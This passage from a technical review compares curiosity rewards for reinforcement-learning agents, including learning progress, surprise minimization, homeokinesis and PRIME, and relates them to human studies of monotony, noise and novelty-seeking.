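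They then let agents explore a three-dimensional maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit, with no reward except curiosity. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, an agent that chose to do nothing saw a random photograph instead of the maze. LPM's agents visited the most places in both noisy versions, 1,434 with the wall and 1,340 with the photographs. Hou and colleagues write that LPM did best in every condition, but in their results EDT was slightly ahead in the maze without noise, with 1,276 places. Averaged over the three versions, LPM led the next best method by 7.6%.

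The difference was larger in a simulation of a car in a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent reached, averaging over five runs. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and showed random numbers.

| Reward | Cells reached without noise | Cells reached with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
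| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from remembered observations (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Another distance-based reward (EME) | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

LPM's performance dropped the least when noise was added, but it ranked only fifth of the seven methods without noise. With noise, its lead over the ensemble was smaller than the variation between its own runs. Here, resistance to noise came with weaker performance when there was none. Noise subtraction did worst without noise, possibly because the network mistook unexplored parts of the valley for random ones.

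On Atari games where two buttons produced random photographs, LPM got the best score in four of six comparisons. In Space Invaders, the photographs lowered LPM's score by 3.9%, while EME, the strongest method there without noise, scored zero. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took at least 40 million. The reward LPM gave the agent in that game declined as the agent learned what it could from the rooms within reach, then jumped when the agent got into a new part of the game. LPM needs about as much computation as noise subtraction and much less than an ensemble, because it trains two networks instead of several full forward models.

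### Slow learning and forgetting

Learning progress depends on the learner as well as on the world. A network may need many examples before its predictions improve. Suppose its error for a switch stays at 0.25 for the first fifty presses and then drops quickly. During those fifty presses the switch gives the same reward as noise, zero on average, so the agent has no reason to keep pressing. It may therefore give up on anything that takes long to learn, including the things it most needs to know. Chance errors make this worse, because if the reward for a single look at noise varies by more than the true progress from a press, the agent has to average over many presses to tell the two apart.

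Hou and colleagues' agents still receive their task reward and act with some randomness, so an agent may still practice a switch even when doing so earns no reward for progress. But the problem is most serious when curiosity is the only reward.

Forgetting causes the opposite mistake. Neural networks often get worse at old predictions while they train on new ones. If an agent learns the readings in the box room and forgets them after a long time elsewhere, it can relearn them and earn the reward again. By moving back and forth between two rooms, it could earn rewards indefinitely without knowing more than it did after the first visit.

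Whether the cycle yields a net reward depends on whether the agent is penalized for forgetting. When the agent returns and predicts badly, LPM's formula gives a negative reward if the error model still predicts the earlier, smaller errors. This penalty could cancel the later gain from relearning. But the error model trains on a short queue of recent errors, so by then it may predict a large error, and there would be no penalty. Raising negative rewards to zero, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues did in their grid worlds, would also remove the penalty. LPM's store of old transitions should reduce forgetting, because the dynamics model keeps training on them while the agent is somewhere else.

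## Agents built to cope with both monotony and noise

Learning Progress Monitoring and similar methods start with a curious agent and try to keep it away from noise. Other methods start with an agent that avoids surprise and have to stop it from sitting still. Later work tries to combine the two approaches in one agent.

### Avoiding surprise in a restless world

SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning) rewards an agent for reaching states that its own recent history makes probable. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, let the agent build a new record of states in each episode. At every step, the agent receives the reward

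$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

where *s<sub>t</sub>* is the new state and θ<sub>t−1</sub> stands for the settings of a model fitted to the earlier states of the episode. This is the surprise with a minus sign. The agent then adds the new state to its record and refits the model. Because the same state can earn different rewards at different times, the policy also receives the model's current settings and the number of steps so far. It can therefore learn to enter an unfamiliar state that will make later states more familiar.

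Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that stands outside in changing weather and can build a shelter. Suppose the weather takes one of eight equally likely forms at each step, which brings 3 bits of surprise per step. Building takes five steps, and each brings 5 bits because the robot has never seen a half-built wall. Inside the finished shelter there is no surprise. Building therefore brings 25 bits in total, which is less than the robot would get by staying outside in any episode of nine steps or more. If the weather never changed, the robot would have no reason to build, because there would be no surprise outside.

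An agent trained with SMiRL learned to play Tetris almost perfectly without any reward from the game, because a player who doesn't clear rows soon faces a board unlike any earlier one. Two novelty-seeking agents, one using random network distillation and the other rewarded for prediction errors in learned features, made increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores fell. In the shooting game Doom, a SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid trained with SMiRL learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, while novelty-seeking agents jumped off.

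To measure how unstable an environment is, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states reached by three policies: SMiRL, random network distillation and random action. In Tetris, entropy was 1.5 higher under random network distillation than under random action and 11.9 lower under SMiRL, for a total of −10.4. A negative total means that an agent can lower the entropy more than it can raise it. The total was −43.4 in one Doom scenario and +14.3 in the Atari game Berzerk. The researchers expected SMiRL to do badly on most Atari games for this reason, and they say that it may find a trivial way to keep entropy low in a static environment.

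Even in a restless world, an agent may need some curiosity to find the calmest place. In one test, enemies chased the agent through hallways, and it could escape to a safe room through doors that moved between episodes. SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to reach the room. Adding a bonus for rarely visited states got the agent there, with more surprise early in the episode and much less later. A novelty bonus also helped the humanoid walk on a treadmill, but it made no difference on the cliff. The two rewards don't cancel out, because the agent measures novelty against everything it has ever seen and surprise only against the current episode.

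A user can also add chosen states to the agent's record before the episode begins. When Berseth and colleagues did this with a checkerboard pattern in Tetris, the agent arranged its blocks to imitate the pattern. The added states act like the prior preferences of active inference, so they can change the agent's goal without changing its reward.

### Making rest unstable

Roboticists had already found that minimizing surprise can leave an agent inactive. In *True autonomy from self-organized adaptivity*, Der and Liebscher trained a small wheeled robot to keep its sensor readings predictable. When they imposed a constant forward speed, it learned useful behavior, such as following a wall or keeping a table tennis ball in front of it. Without the imposed speed, the robot could keep its readings predictable by doing nothing.

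They solved this by having the robot's model work backwards in time. After each step, the model reconstructs the previous sensor reading from the new one, and the robot adjusts its controller to make the reconstruction more accurate. Suppose the robot senses only its own speed *x*, which changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = c\,x_t + \xi_t$$

where *c* is a setting of the controller and ξ is a small random disturbance. A model that knows *c* predicts the next speed with an error of ξ, whatever the value of *c*. But its reconstruction of the previous speed is *x<sub>t+1</sub>*/*c*, which has an error of ξ/*c*. The robot can therefore reduce the backward error by raising *c*. While *c* is below 1, any movement dies away. Once *c* is above 1, the smallest disturbance grows, and the robot starts to move.

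Real motors have a maximum speed, so the movement can't grow forever. Der and Liebscher found that their robot drove forward for a while, reversed, and drove on again at irregular intervals. When it hit an obstacle, its wheels no longer turned as commanded. The error grew, the controller learned faster, and the robot backed away almost at once.

Der and Martius (2011) call the resulting interplay of body, controller and learning homeokinesis in *A General Approach to Self-Organization*. The name contrasts with homeostasis, in which an organism keeps its internal conditions steady. In *Artificial Life from the Principle of Homeokinesis*, Der (2008) applied the method to simulated robots shaped like a dog, snakes and humans. The dog began in a "do nothing" state and after about an hour was jumping and hopping on its hind legs. It also climbed over barriers, but often climbed back because it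 had no goal of getting out.

These demonstrations don't compare the method with any other, but they show that a robot can avoid inactivity without a reward for novelty. The method doesn't make the robot curious, though. A robot in the dark room would move because its controller makes rest unstable, and it would keep moving when it had nothing left to learn. Der reports that after 10 to 20 hours a humanoid robot used fewer kinds of movement than at first and kept each one up for longer.

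### Taking turns

Another approach is to give one agent both motives. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021), two policies compete for control of one body. One tries to raise the entropy of what the body observes, and the other tries to lower it. The first should lead the body into increasingly surprising situations, which the second then has to master.

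Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the competition with a fixed schedule. Their motivating example is a household robot that does the same chores every day but may one day have to put out a fire. Their agent has one neural network with two sets of skills, where a skill is the behavior the network produces when given a particular list of numbers as an extra input. The agent uses skills that are rewarded for surprise in the first half of each episode and skills that are penalized for it in the second. It measures surprise by how much each change of state differs from the most similar changes in its experience.

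The researchers trained this agent for 2 million steps without a task, then gave it 100,000 steps to learn one of twelve tasks with a simulated walker, a four-legged robot or a robot arm. Its average score, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the runs, was 6% higher than that of the surprise-seeking method it extends. Most of the gain came from the four-legged robot, which scored 635 at walking, compared with 460 under the surprise-seeking method. When the researchers added random disturbances to the walker's movements, the surprise-seeking method did worse, while the agent was almost unaffected.

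Zhao and colleagues found that the two rewards needed separate sets of skills. When they applied both rewards to the same set, the agent performed poorly because the network had to learn both to raise and to lower the same quantity.

The timetable is less helpful for the three rooms. An agent that could move freely between them would spend the first five of its ten steps in front of the noise, where it expects 15 bits of surprise, and the other five in the dark room. It would never press a switch in the box room. The useful results on the robots probably depend on an environment without a screen of pure noise, where seeking surprise leads to varied movements and avoiding it leads to steady ones. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their agent switches from one to the other halfway through every episode, regardless of what is happening. A more sophisticated rule did better but needed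 tuning and more computation.

### Letting the agent choose

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose for itself whether to seek or avoid surprise in each episode. It uses a bandit rule, named after slot machines, which favors the option that has paid best so far but gives a bonus to an option it has seldom tried. The payoff is not a task score. At the end of an episode, the agent calculates the entropy *H* of the states it visited and compares it with the entropy *H*<sub>rand</sub> that an agent acting at random would have produced:

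$$f = \left|\frac{H - H_{\mathrm{rand}}}{H_{\mathrm{rand}}}\right|$$

A random agent doesn't respond to what it observes, so a large difference in either direction suggests that the learning agent has some control over its surroundings. Berseth and colleagues made much the same comparison with their sum, but the bandit makes it during training.

The researchers tested the agent in a maze where nothing else moves, and on a grid where it can catch butterflies that move randomly. Their model records separately how often each cell contains the agent and how often it contains a butterfly. On a grid of 100 cells, six butterflies spread evenly would contribute about 33 bits of entropy, while the agent's own movement could contribute at most about 8. The agent can therefore lower the entropy far more by catching butterflies early than it can raise it by moving around. In the maze, it can change the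 entropy only by moving.

The pure surprise minimizer stood still in the maze but caught butterflies on the grid. The pure maximizer found the maze's exit but avoided butterflies. The adaptive agent chose to seek surprise in the maze and to avoid it in Tetris and on a large 32-by-32 butterfly grid. On that grid, it caught more than half of the butterflies.

On a smaller grid of 10 by 10 cells, however, the agent chose to seek surprise and avoid the butterflies. A random agent already catches most of them there, so avoiding them makes as much difference as catching them. The adaptive agent did the same on the large grid when Hugessen and colleagues added many butterflies. With moderate numbers, it kept switching between seeking and avoiding surprise. The rule therefore favors behavior that a random agent would not show, which need not be useful. In simplified Atari games, the adaptive agent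 did as well at Freeway as an agent trained on the score, but in Space Invaders and Seaquest the score had little to do with entropy.

This rule would probably fail on a television with a remote control. Suppose the agent has five actions, one of which is pressing a button that makes a blank screen show one of eight random images. An agent that acts at random sees the blank screen 80% of the time, and the entropy of its states is 1.32 bits. Always pressing the button raises the entropy to 3 bits, an increase of 127%, and never pressing it lowers the entropy to zero, a decrease of 100%. The bandit would favor pressing the button, because the agent does control how much noise it sees. None of the environments in the study contained such a button.

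### One reward for both conditions

Furutanpey and Dustdar object that a switching agent has to learn from a reward that keeps changing even though the environment stays the same. (Hugessen and colleagues reduce this problem by including the current choice in what the agent observes.) In a July 2026 preprint, they propose a single reward, which they call PRIME. Its target is the information gain minus a penalty for irreducible surprise:

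$$U = I(o;\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[o\mid\theta]$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty. This equals expected surprise minus (1 + λ) times its irreducible part. An agent with this reward should explore as long as it has something to learn and then prefer the calmest place it can find. It needs no preferences about what it observes.

The table shows the score for one step in each of the three rooms and for the first flip of the bent coin, with λ set to 0.5, the weight Furutanpey and Dustdar used in their experiments.

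| Option | Information gain | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Box room, new switch | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Noise room | 0 bits | 1.5 bits | -1.5 |
| Bent coin, first flip | 0.28 bits | 0.36 bits | -0.08 |

The agent goes to the box room first. Once it knows all four readings, it is indifferent between the box room and the dark room but still avoids the noise, unlike the earlier agent that minimized expected free energy without preferences.

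The penalty can keep the agent from learning. The agent could learn something from the first coin flip, but staying in the dark scores higher, and later flips score even lower than the first. It would flip the coin only if λ were below about 0.39. Many things worth learning are partly random, so an agent with a heavy penalty would avoid them.

PRIME was meant to estimate information gain from the disagreement among five networks, but the networks' estimates soon became almost identical. The working version instead uses a bonus that falls as the agent repeats an action in the same situation. The agent estimates the penalty from how much the next observation varies, and reduces the penalty when it predicts something new in the next four steps. It holds its reward fixed for 1,000 steps at a time so that it can learn from a stable target.

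### PRIME on two small grids

Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME on their own versions of the 10-by-10 maze and butterfly grid, using the same settings for both. The maze is a winding corridor with a flag at the end. The butterfly grid has six butterflies, which move at random and disappear when the agent catches them. Each episode lasts 100 steps. They ran each learning method 15 times from different random starting points, for 250,000 steps on the butterfly grid and 200,000 in the maze. To get the best-stretch figures, they took each run's highest average over 20 consecutive episodes, then averaged those across the 15 runs.

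| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Butterflies, best stretch | Share of episodes reaching the maze exit, best stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 2.29 | Not reported | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 3.94 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 1.72 | 2.99 | 1.00 |
| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 4.32 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 5.01 | 0.79 |
| Agent trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 5.66 | 0.93 |

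SMiRL failed in the maze because standing still gave it the best reward. The ensemble reached the exit reliably but caught fewer butterflies than the random walker. PRIME did reasonably well on both grids and caught the most butterflies of any agent without a task reward.

But random network distillation also did well on both grids. It caught 0.21 fewer butterflies per episode than PRIME and did better in the maze. There it reached the exit in every episode of its best stretch in all 15 runs, while PRIME did so in only one. The results therefore don't show that an agent needs a penalty for randomness, or a reward designed for both conditions, to do well on these two tests. Furutanpey and Dustdar chose PRIME's settings for these two grids together but ran the other methods with their published settings, which may have given PRIME a slight advantage.

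SMiRL also does less well than one might expect on the butterfly grid, an environment that should suit it. It catches 2.71 butterflies per episode, not many more than the 2.45 an agent would catch by going to the center of the grid and staying there.

Avoiding surprise probably contributes little to PRIME's success with butterflies. Its novelty bonus depends on the agent's position, its action and the number of butterflies left, but not on where the butterflies are. Each catch therefore makes familiar positions count as new again. Furutanpey and Dustdar describe the agent on this grid as a novelty seeker. The prospect of novelty completely canceled the penalty for randomness in 70% of the training batches on the grid and 94% in the maze.

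The researchers deliberately left out the butterflies' positions, arguing that an agent has nothing to learn from them because the butterflies move at random. That is correct for this grid, but the designers knew it in advance. An agent in an unfamiliar environment would have to find out for itself which changes are random.

By the end of training, every agent with only an intrinsic reward had largely stopped reaching the exit of the maze. PRIME reached it in 4% of its last 20 episodes. Furutanpey and Dustdar say their theory predicts this, because a fully explored maze offers no more information. They suggest keeping a copy of the agent from its best period and then training it on a task. Someone would still have to decide when that period was, and the experiment's measure was how often the agent reached the exit, which the agent was never rewarded for. They also point out that a falling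 novelty bonus could be a sign that the agent has finished exploring.

Neither grid tests whether the agent can resist lasting noise. The maze has no noise, and on the butterfly grid the noise disappears as the agent catches the butterflies. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge this and leave such a test for later, along with directly comparing their agent with the switching agents. The adaptive agent would be an interesting comparison, since Hugessen and colleagues found that it avoided butterflies on a grid of this size.

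## What people do with monotony and with noise

The dark-room objection relies on the assumption that living creatures leave dark rooms, and the noisy-TV problem on the assumption that a sensible creature soon tires of static. Psychologists have tested both assumptions on people. There is fairly strong evidence that people avoid monotony, though it is less clear why. The evidence that they soon tire of noise is mixed.

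### Paying people to do nothing

In the 1950s, Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University paid students to lie on a bed for as long as they were willing. They wore goggles that let in light but no shapes, and cardboard cuffs that reached past their fingertips. They heard only the hum of a fan. The students were comfortable and could eat whenever they asked, but they were surprisingly unwilling to stay (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966, *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*). Time's *Twilight of the Brain* reported that some lasted six days, while others gave up a $20 wage after one day. Many had hallucinations, and Heron (1957), in *The pathology of boredom*, also described impaired thinking and childish emotional reactions.

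These conditions came close to Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room, which meets all the body's needs. Hunger and thirst therefore can't explain why the students left.

Myers and colleagues used a literal dark room. They showed soundproof, lightproof cubicles to 551 soldiers who had just finished training, and 401 volunteered. They picked 176 of the volunteers at random to spend four days alone in a cubicle and compared them with an equal number who lived normally. The men in the cubicles could ask to leave at any time, and more than a third did. All of them found the experience unpleasant. They grew more restless from day to day and were often very restless shortly before asking to leave.

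Almost two-thirds of the men stayed to the end, but they were soldiers who had agreed to four days and knew when it would be over. We can't tell how long they would have stayed if they had been free to choose. The volunteers were also more venturesome than the men who refused, so the study may have missed the people who would have disliked the cubicle most.

The men grew more restless as time passed, whereas the day animal trapped in a cave in the earlier example found darkness less surprising the longer it stayed. Four days are short compared with about twenty years of daylight, so the men's expectations should hardly have changed, but any change should have made the dark easier to bear. Their growing restlessness fits Hohwy's variant better, because there the agent becomes less sure of the room over time. It also fits ordinary boredom.

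The men in the cubicles wanted to hear meaningful sounds more than the other soldiers did, and meaningless noise annoyed them more. A surprise maximizer would have welcomed the noise. But people expect to hear meaningful sound and also get information from it, so this result doesn't favor either of the two main replies to the dark-room objection.

Some of the more dramatic effects may have had little to do with monotony. Orne and Scheibe (1964) put twenty male students, one at a time, in an ordinary well-lit room for four hours. Each had a sandwich, water and a stack of optional sums, and could hear traffic and birdsong. Beforehand, ten met an experimenter in a white coat, saw a tray labeled "Emergency Tray", signed an intimidating release form, and learned how to use a panic button. The other ten were told they were a control group. Afterwards, the two groups differed on several tests that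 earlier researchers had used to show the effects of deprivation. Myers and colleagues also found that soldiers who spent only a short time in the dark reported visions as often as those who spent days there.

This weakens the evidence from hallucinations more than the evidence that people leave. But Orne and Scheibe point out that a panic button suggests to people that something intolerable may happen, which could encourage them to press it.

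### Alone with a shock button

Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) found in *Just think* that people may dislike having nothing to do, even for a few minutes. In one of their eleven studies, students felt an electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. Each then sat alone for 15 minutes in a bare room, where they were asked to enjoy their thoughts but could press a button to repeat the shock. Wilson and colleagues analyzed the 42 students who had said they would pay. Of these, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women shocked themselves at least once, and one man did so 190 times. The researchers concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they chose to shock themselves.

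In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) reanalyzed the data and disagreed. Most of the 42 participants never pressed the button, and only 17% pressed it more than twice. On average, participants rated the time alone as "somewhat enjoyable", and those who shocked themselves enjoyed it about as much as those who didn't. When asked why they pressed the button, 14 of the 18 who did so mentioned curiosity about the shock or interest in it, and only four mentioned boredom.

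Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *Would you fund this movie?*, replied that these people had already felt the shock, so they had little to be curious about. One of them wanted to see whether it would hurt as much the second time. Wilson and colleagues also doubted that people can report their own motives accurately, and pointed out that the enjoyment ratings covered the whole period, including any relief the shocks provided.

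If people press the shock button to escape their thoughts, they should choose the mildest distraction available. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, tested this in four experiments with 254 people. They adjusted the shock for each person until it was slightly painful, then made it 30% stronger.

| Experiment | What people could press | Share who shocked themselves |
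|---|---|---|
| 1 (70 people) | Weaker, familiar, stronger or random shock | 89% |
| 2 (59 people) | The same, after trying each button once | 80% |
| 3 (34 people analyzed) | No shock, weaker, familiar or stronger shock | 88% |
| 4 (91 people analyzed) | One shock button, with or without help in thinking of pleasant or unpleasant things | 59% |

In the third experiment, people had a harmless button to amuse themselves with, but most also shocked themselves. In the fourth, people with pleasant thoughts to occupy them shocked themselves about as often as people with unpleasant ones. Both results count against the idea that people were mainly escaping from their thoughts.

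Eder and colleagues favor curiosity, and they cite the drop from 89% to 80% as evidence that trying the buttons beforehand partly satisfied it. But their test appears to treat the 89% as exact. If we allow for chance in both groups, a drop this large would occur about one time in ten even if trying the buttons made no difference. The median number of shocks also rose, from 10 in the first experiment to 22 in the second.

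The timing of the presses is better evidence for curiosity. People pressed the buttons most in the first few minutes and less as time went on, whereas boredom should have grown. But in the third experiment, the median participant took 28 shocks after trying every button, far more than anyone needs to learn what a shock feels like. Explanations based on information have trouble accounting for these extra shocks, as they do for the tenth rollercoaster ride.

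### Infants looking away

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin (2012) showed seven- and eight-month-old babies objects appearing on a screen in sequences that varied in predictability. They calculated how surprising each event was with a model that learned the probabilities from the sequence so far, and recorded when each baby looked away. The babies were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising, and least likely when it was moderately surprising.

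Infants looked away from both the predictable events and the surprising ones. A surprise minimizer would have kept watching the predictable events, and a surprise maximizer would have kept watching the surprising ones, so the result counts against both as accounts of infant attention. It also fits the idea that infants attend to what they can learn, since an event far from anything they expect may be hard to learn from.

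But an event can be moderately surprising without being informative. Flipping an untried switch in the box room and flipping a coin known to be fair both bring 1 bit of surprise, but only the switch offers something to learn. A baby that preferred about 1 bit of surprise per event would never lose interest in the coin. To show that babies prefer information, an experiment would have to present equally surprising events, some learnable and some not.

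### A television with fifty channels

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested adults on something much closer to the noisy television. They moved through a network of images by clicking one of three disks below each image. Six images led step by step to a goal, and two were traps that sent people back to the start. At the fourth step, one disk led to a random choice among fifty further images. From each of those, one disk always led back and the other two led to another random image. Each random jump therefore carried 5.6 bits of surprise.

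Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the experimenters made the chance of reaching two of them almost zero. Each participant therefore kept reaching the same goal, worth 2 francs for some people, 3 for others and 4 for the rest. The researchers analyzed data from 57 of the 63 participants.

On their first search, people learned to avoid the traps, but the share of their moves spent in the random part rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half of the search to the second. On later searches, the 2-franc group spent the most time in the random part and the 4-franc group the least. The 2-franc group also took about as long on the last search as on the second, so there was no sign that the random images were losing their appeal. The participants were not simply lost, since 30 of the 57 drew the whole route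 to the goal correctly when the researchers asked them to draw the network afterwards.

The 2-franc group had a good reason to keep looking, because finding the 4-franc goal on the second search could have earned them up to 8 francs more, and for all they knew, the random images might have led to it. The 4-franc group is a better test of whether noise itself attracts people, because no other goal could have paid them more than the one they had found. Some of them still went into the random part, though less than the others did.

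The researchers excluded four people for apparent inattention because each took more than three times their group's average number of steps on the later searches. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group, which originally had 20 members. They may have been inattentive, but people trapped by the random images would also have taken many extra steps. The analysis may therefore understate how strongly the noise attracted people with nothing to gain.

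Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four learning models to people's choices. The models differed only in their intrinsic reward, which was novelty, information gain, surprise or nothing. Novelty here means how rarely a person has seen an image. The novelty model best predicted the choices of people it had not been fitted to, followed by the information-gain model. The novelty model predicted just over 40% of individual choices on the first search and more than 60% by the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. The models have about 30 parameters, and the researchers describe them as summaries of behavior that may not reflect how people think.

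Visits to the random part are spread across its fifty images, so each one stays rarer than the images on the main route. This may be why novelty still attracts people after they have worked out that the jumps are random, even though an ideal information seeker would have lost interest by then.

The result seems to contradict the common belief that people aren't drawn in by noisy televisions. Modirshanechi and colleagues reply that their participants were changing channels, each showing something different, as in the maze with the remote control, rather than passively watching static. They compare this with endless scrolling on social media. People probably see one screen of static as much like the next, so static would quickly stop being novel.

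### Which signal people follow

Alexandr Ten and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested whether people follow learning progress, meaning recent improvement in their success rate. People chose freely among four learning activities of different difficulty, one of which was random and so impossible to learn. They used their success rate to avoid activities that were too easy, but the models that best explained their choices also included learning progress. Hou and colleagues cite this study as the inspiration for Learning Progress Monitoring.

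Differences between the tasks can reconcile these findings. Ten and colleagues' participants were learning, and could see from their own answers whether they were improving. Modirshanechi and colleagues' participants were searching for money, so it was reasonable to look in places they had seldom visited. *Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier study from the same group, found that novelty also explained people's choices best in a similar search. It suggests that people asked to draw the most accurate map might instead seek out what they are uncertain about. A test could give two groups the same network of images and ask one to find the goal and the other to map the network. If the task explains the difference, only the second group should lose interest in the random part.

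*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* describes a design that uses no money. People explore with minimal instructions while the researchers vary how noisy each stimulus is and how quickly it changes. Someone who follows learning progress should leave a stimulus once they can learn nothing more from it, even if it still looks new.

### Telling the explanations apart

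None of these researchers measured free energy, which would have required specifying each participant's beliefs and preferences. The soldiers' requests to leave fit both the reply that people expect light and company and the reply that people seek information, since a dark cubicle offers so little. They also fit the simple explanation that people find boredom unpleasant and try to end it. All three predict that people will leave, so the useful evidence is what people choose instead.

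Suppose volunteers spend a day in a comfortable dark room with three buttons, each of which lights up a screen for a few seconds. The first always shows the same photograph of the volunteer's street. The second shows the next item in an unfamiliar sequence of patterns that follows a hidden rule. The third shows a new random pattern, and the volunteers know it is random.

| If people mainly | Photograph of the street | Sequence with a hidden rule | Random patterns |
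|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a familiar, lit world | Keep pressing | Little interest | Little interest |
| Seek information | Little interest | Press until they know the rule | Little interest |
| Seek novelty | Soon lose interest | Press while the patterns are new | Keep pressing |
| Want relief from boredom | Press, more often as time passes | The same | The same |

People could have several of these motives at once, and the pattern of presses over the day would then show how much each one mattered. The experiment couldn't separate an expectation of daylight from a liking for it. To do that, researchers could repeat it with people who had just spent a winter in the polar night. These volunteers should press the button for the street less often than others do if people's expectations come from recent experience, and more often if they want daylight because they have missed it.

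## What a curiosity objective must get right

Psychologists have to infer which signal people follow, but someone who builds a curious agent chooses its signal. The failures described so far suggest five tests for that choice. A curiosity reward should pay:

1. nothing for staying in a dark room that the agent already knows,
2. nothing for watching randomness whose odds the agent already knows,
3. nothing for setting off such randomness, as with a television's remote control,
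4. something for facts that the agent can still learn, and
5. nothing for those facts once it knows them.

Schmidhuber expressed the last requirement in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), writing that without outside rewards "known beauty is boring".

The table applies the tests to the three rooms and to a blank screen that shows one of eight random images when the agent presses a button. Each figure is the reward in bits for one step, calculated exactly from the agent's beliefs. Where the tests require no reward, a penalty also passes.

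| Reward | Dark room | Noise room | Button for a random image | Box room, new switch | Box room, known switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding surprise | 0 | -3 | -3 | -1 | 0 |
| Seeking surprise | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Information gain, with each image modeled as a hidden state | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Information gain minus half the irreducible surprise (PRIME's target) | 0 | -1.5 | -1.5 | 1 | 0 |
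| Learning progress | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compression progress, counting the size of the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that avoids surprise fails only on new facts, and one that seeks surprise fails only on randomness. Information gain passes every test unless the agent's model treats each image as a hidden state, in which case it fails both tests on randomness. A designer therefore has to test a reward together with the model that computes it. Neural-network estimates of a reward can also fail where the exact reward passes, as ensembles did in Mario. Expected free energy ranks the options as information gain does when the agent has no preferences, but a strong enough preference for darkness makes the dark room the best choice. The table leaves out bonuses for rarely seen states because they aren't measured in bits.

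Empowerment rewards an agent for being able to influence what happens. It measures how much the agent's action could reveal about the next observation, if the agent chose its actions to make that amount as large as possible. In the dark room and the noise room, nothing the agent does makes a difference, so its empowerment is zero. The button gives it 1 bit, because it can choose between a blank screen and a picture. In the box room, an agent that hasn't tried any switches has no influence, because it expects 0 and 1 equally whichever switch it presses. Once it knows one switch that shows 0 and another that shows 1, it can choose the reading and has 1 bit. So empowerment rewards the agent in the box room only after it has learned what some of the switches do. An agent that planned ahead might press switches to gain this influence, but it could stop as soon as it had found a switch for each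 reading.

### Facts that aren't worth learning

A reward can pass all five tests and still lead an agent to learn useless things. Suppose there is a book of 10,000 random digits next to the box room. The digits never change, so the agent can learn them. Each digit provides 3.3 bits of information, while a new switch provides 1. An agent that is rewarded for information and reads one digit per step would finish the book before touching the switches.

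The same thing happens with a recording of static. An hour of 10-by-10 black or white pictures, at 25 pictures a second, contains 9 million bits. An agent that knows that live static is random gains nothing by watching it, but an agent with enough memory would gain from the recording until it had seen all of it. An agent rewarded for learning progress would also watch the recording if it could memorize the pictures and recognize them when they repeated.

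An objective based on compression progress can avoid rewarding an agent for memorizing noise. Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes curiosity as a desire for data with regularities the observer hasn't yet discovered. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) explain in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that a full accounting must include the bits needed to describe the model as well as those needed to describe the data with the model's help. Memorizing a random digit shortens the data by 3.3 bits but lengthens the model by 3.3 bits, so the agent saves nothing.

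But the last row of the table shows a problem with this accounting. The readings in the box room are arbitrary too. If the agent already knows that they never change, learning one moves 1 bit from the data to the model, and the reward is zero. The book is in effect a bigger box room, with digits in place of switches. A reward that depends only on how much the agent learns can't reward learning the switches without also rewarding learning the digits. To do that, it would also have to depend on what the readings are useful for.

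### Rules that look like chance

Some sequences follow a rule that a learner can't find. A pseudorandom number generator is a program that turns a short random number, called the seed, into a much longer sequence that looks random. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk in which the sequence is exponentially longer than the seed, so a 20-bit seed would produce about a million bits.

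An agent that can't search through the million or so possible seeds has to treat the sequence as noise, although a short rule produces all of it. The agent earns no reward and moves on. If it later comes across the seed, it can replace its record of the sequence with the seed and the generator program. This saves nearly a million bits, so an agent rewarded for compression progress would find the seed enormously interesting. According to Looks, most people would find it very uninteresting.

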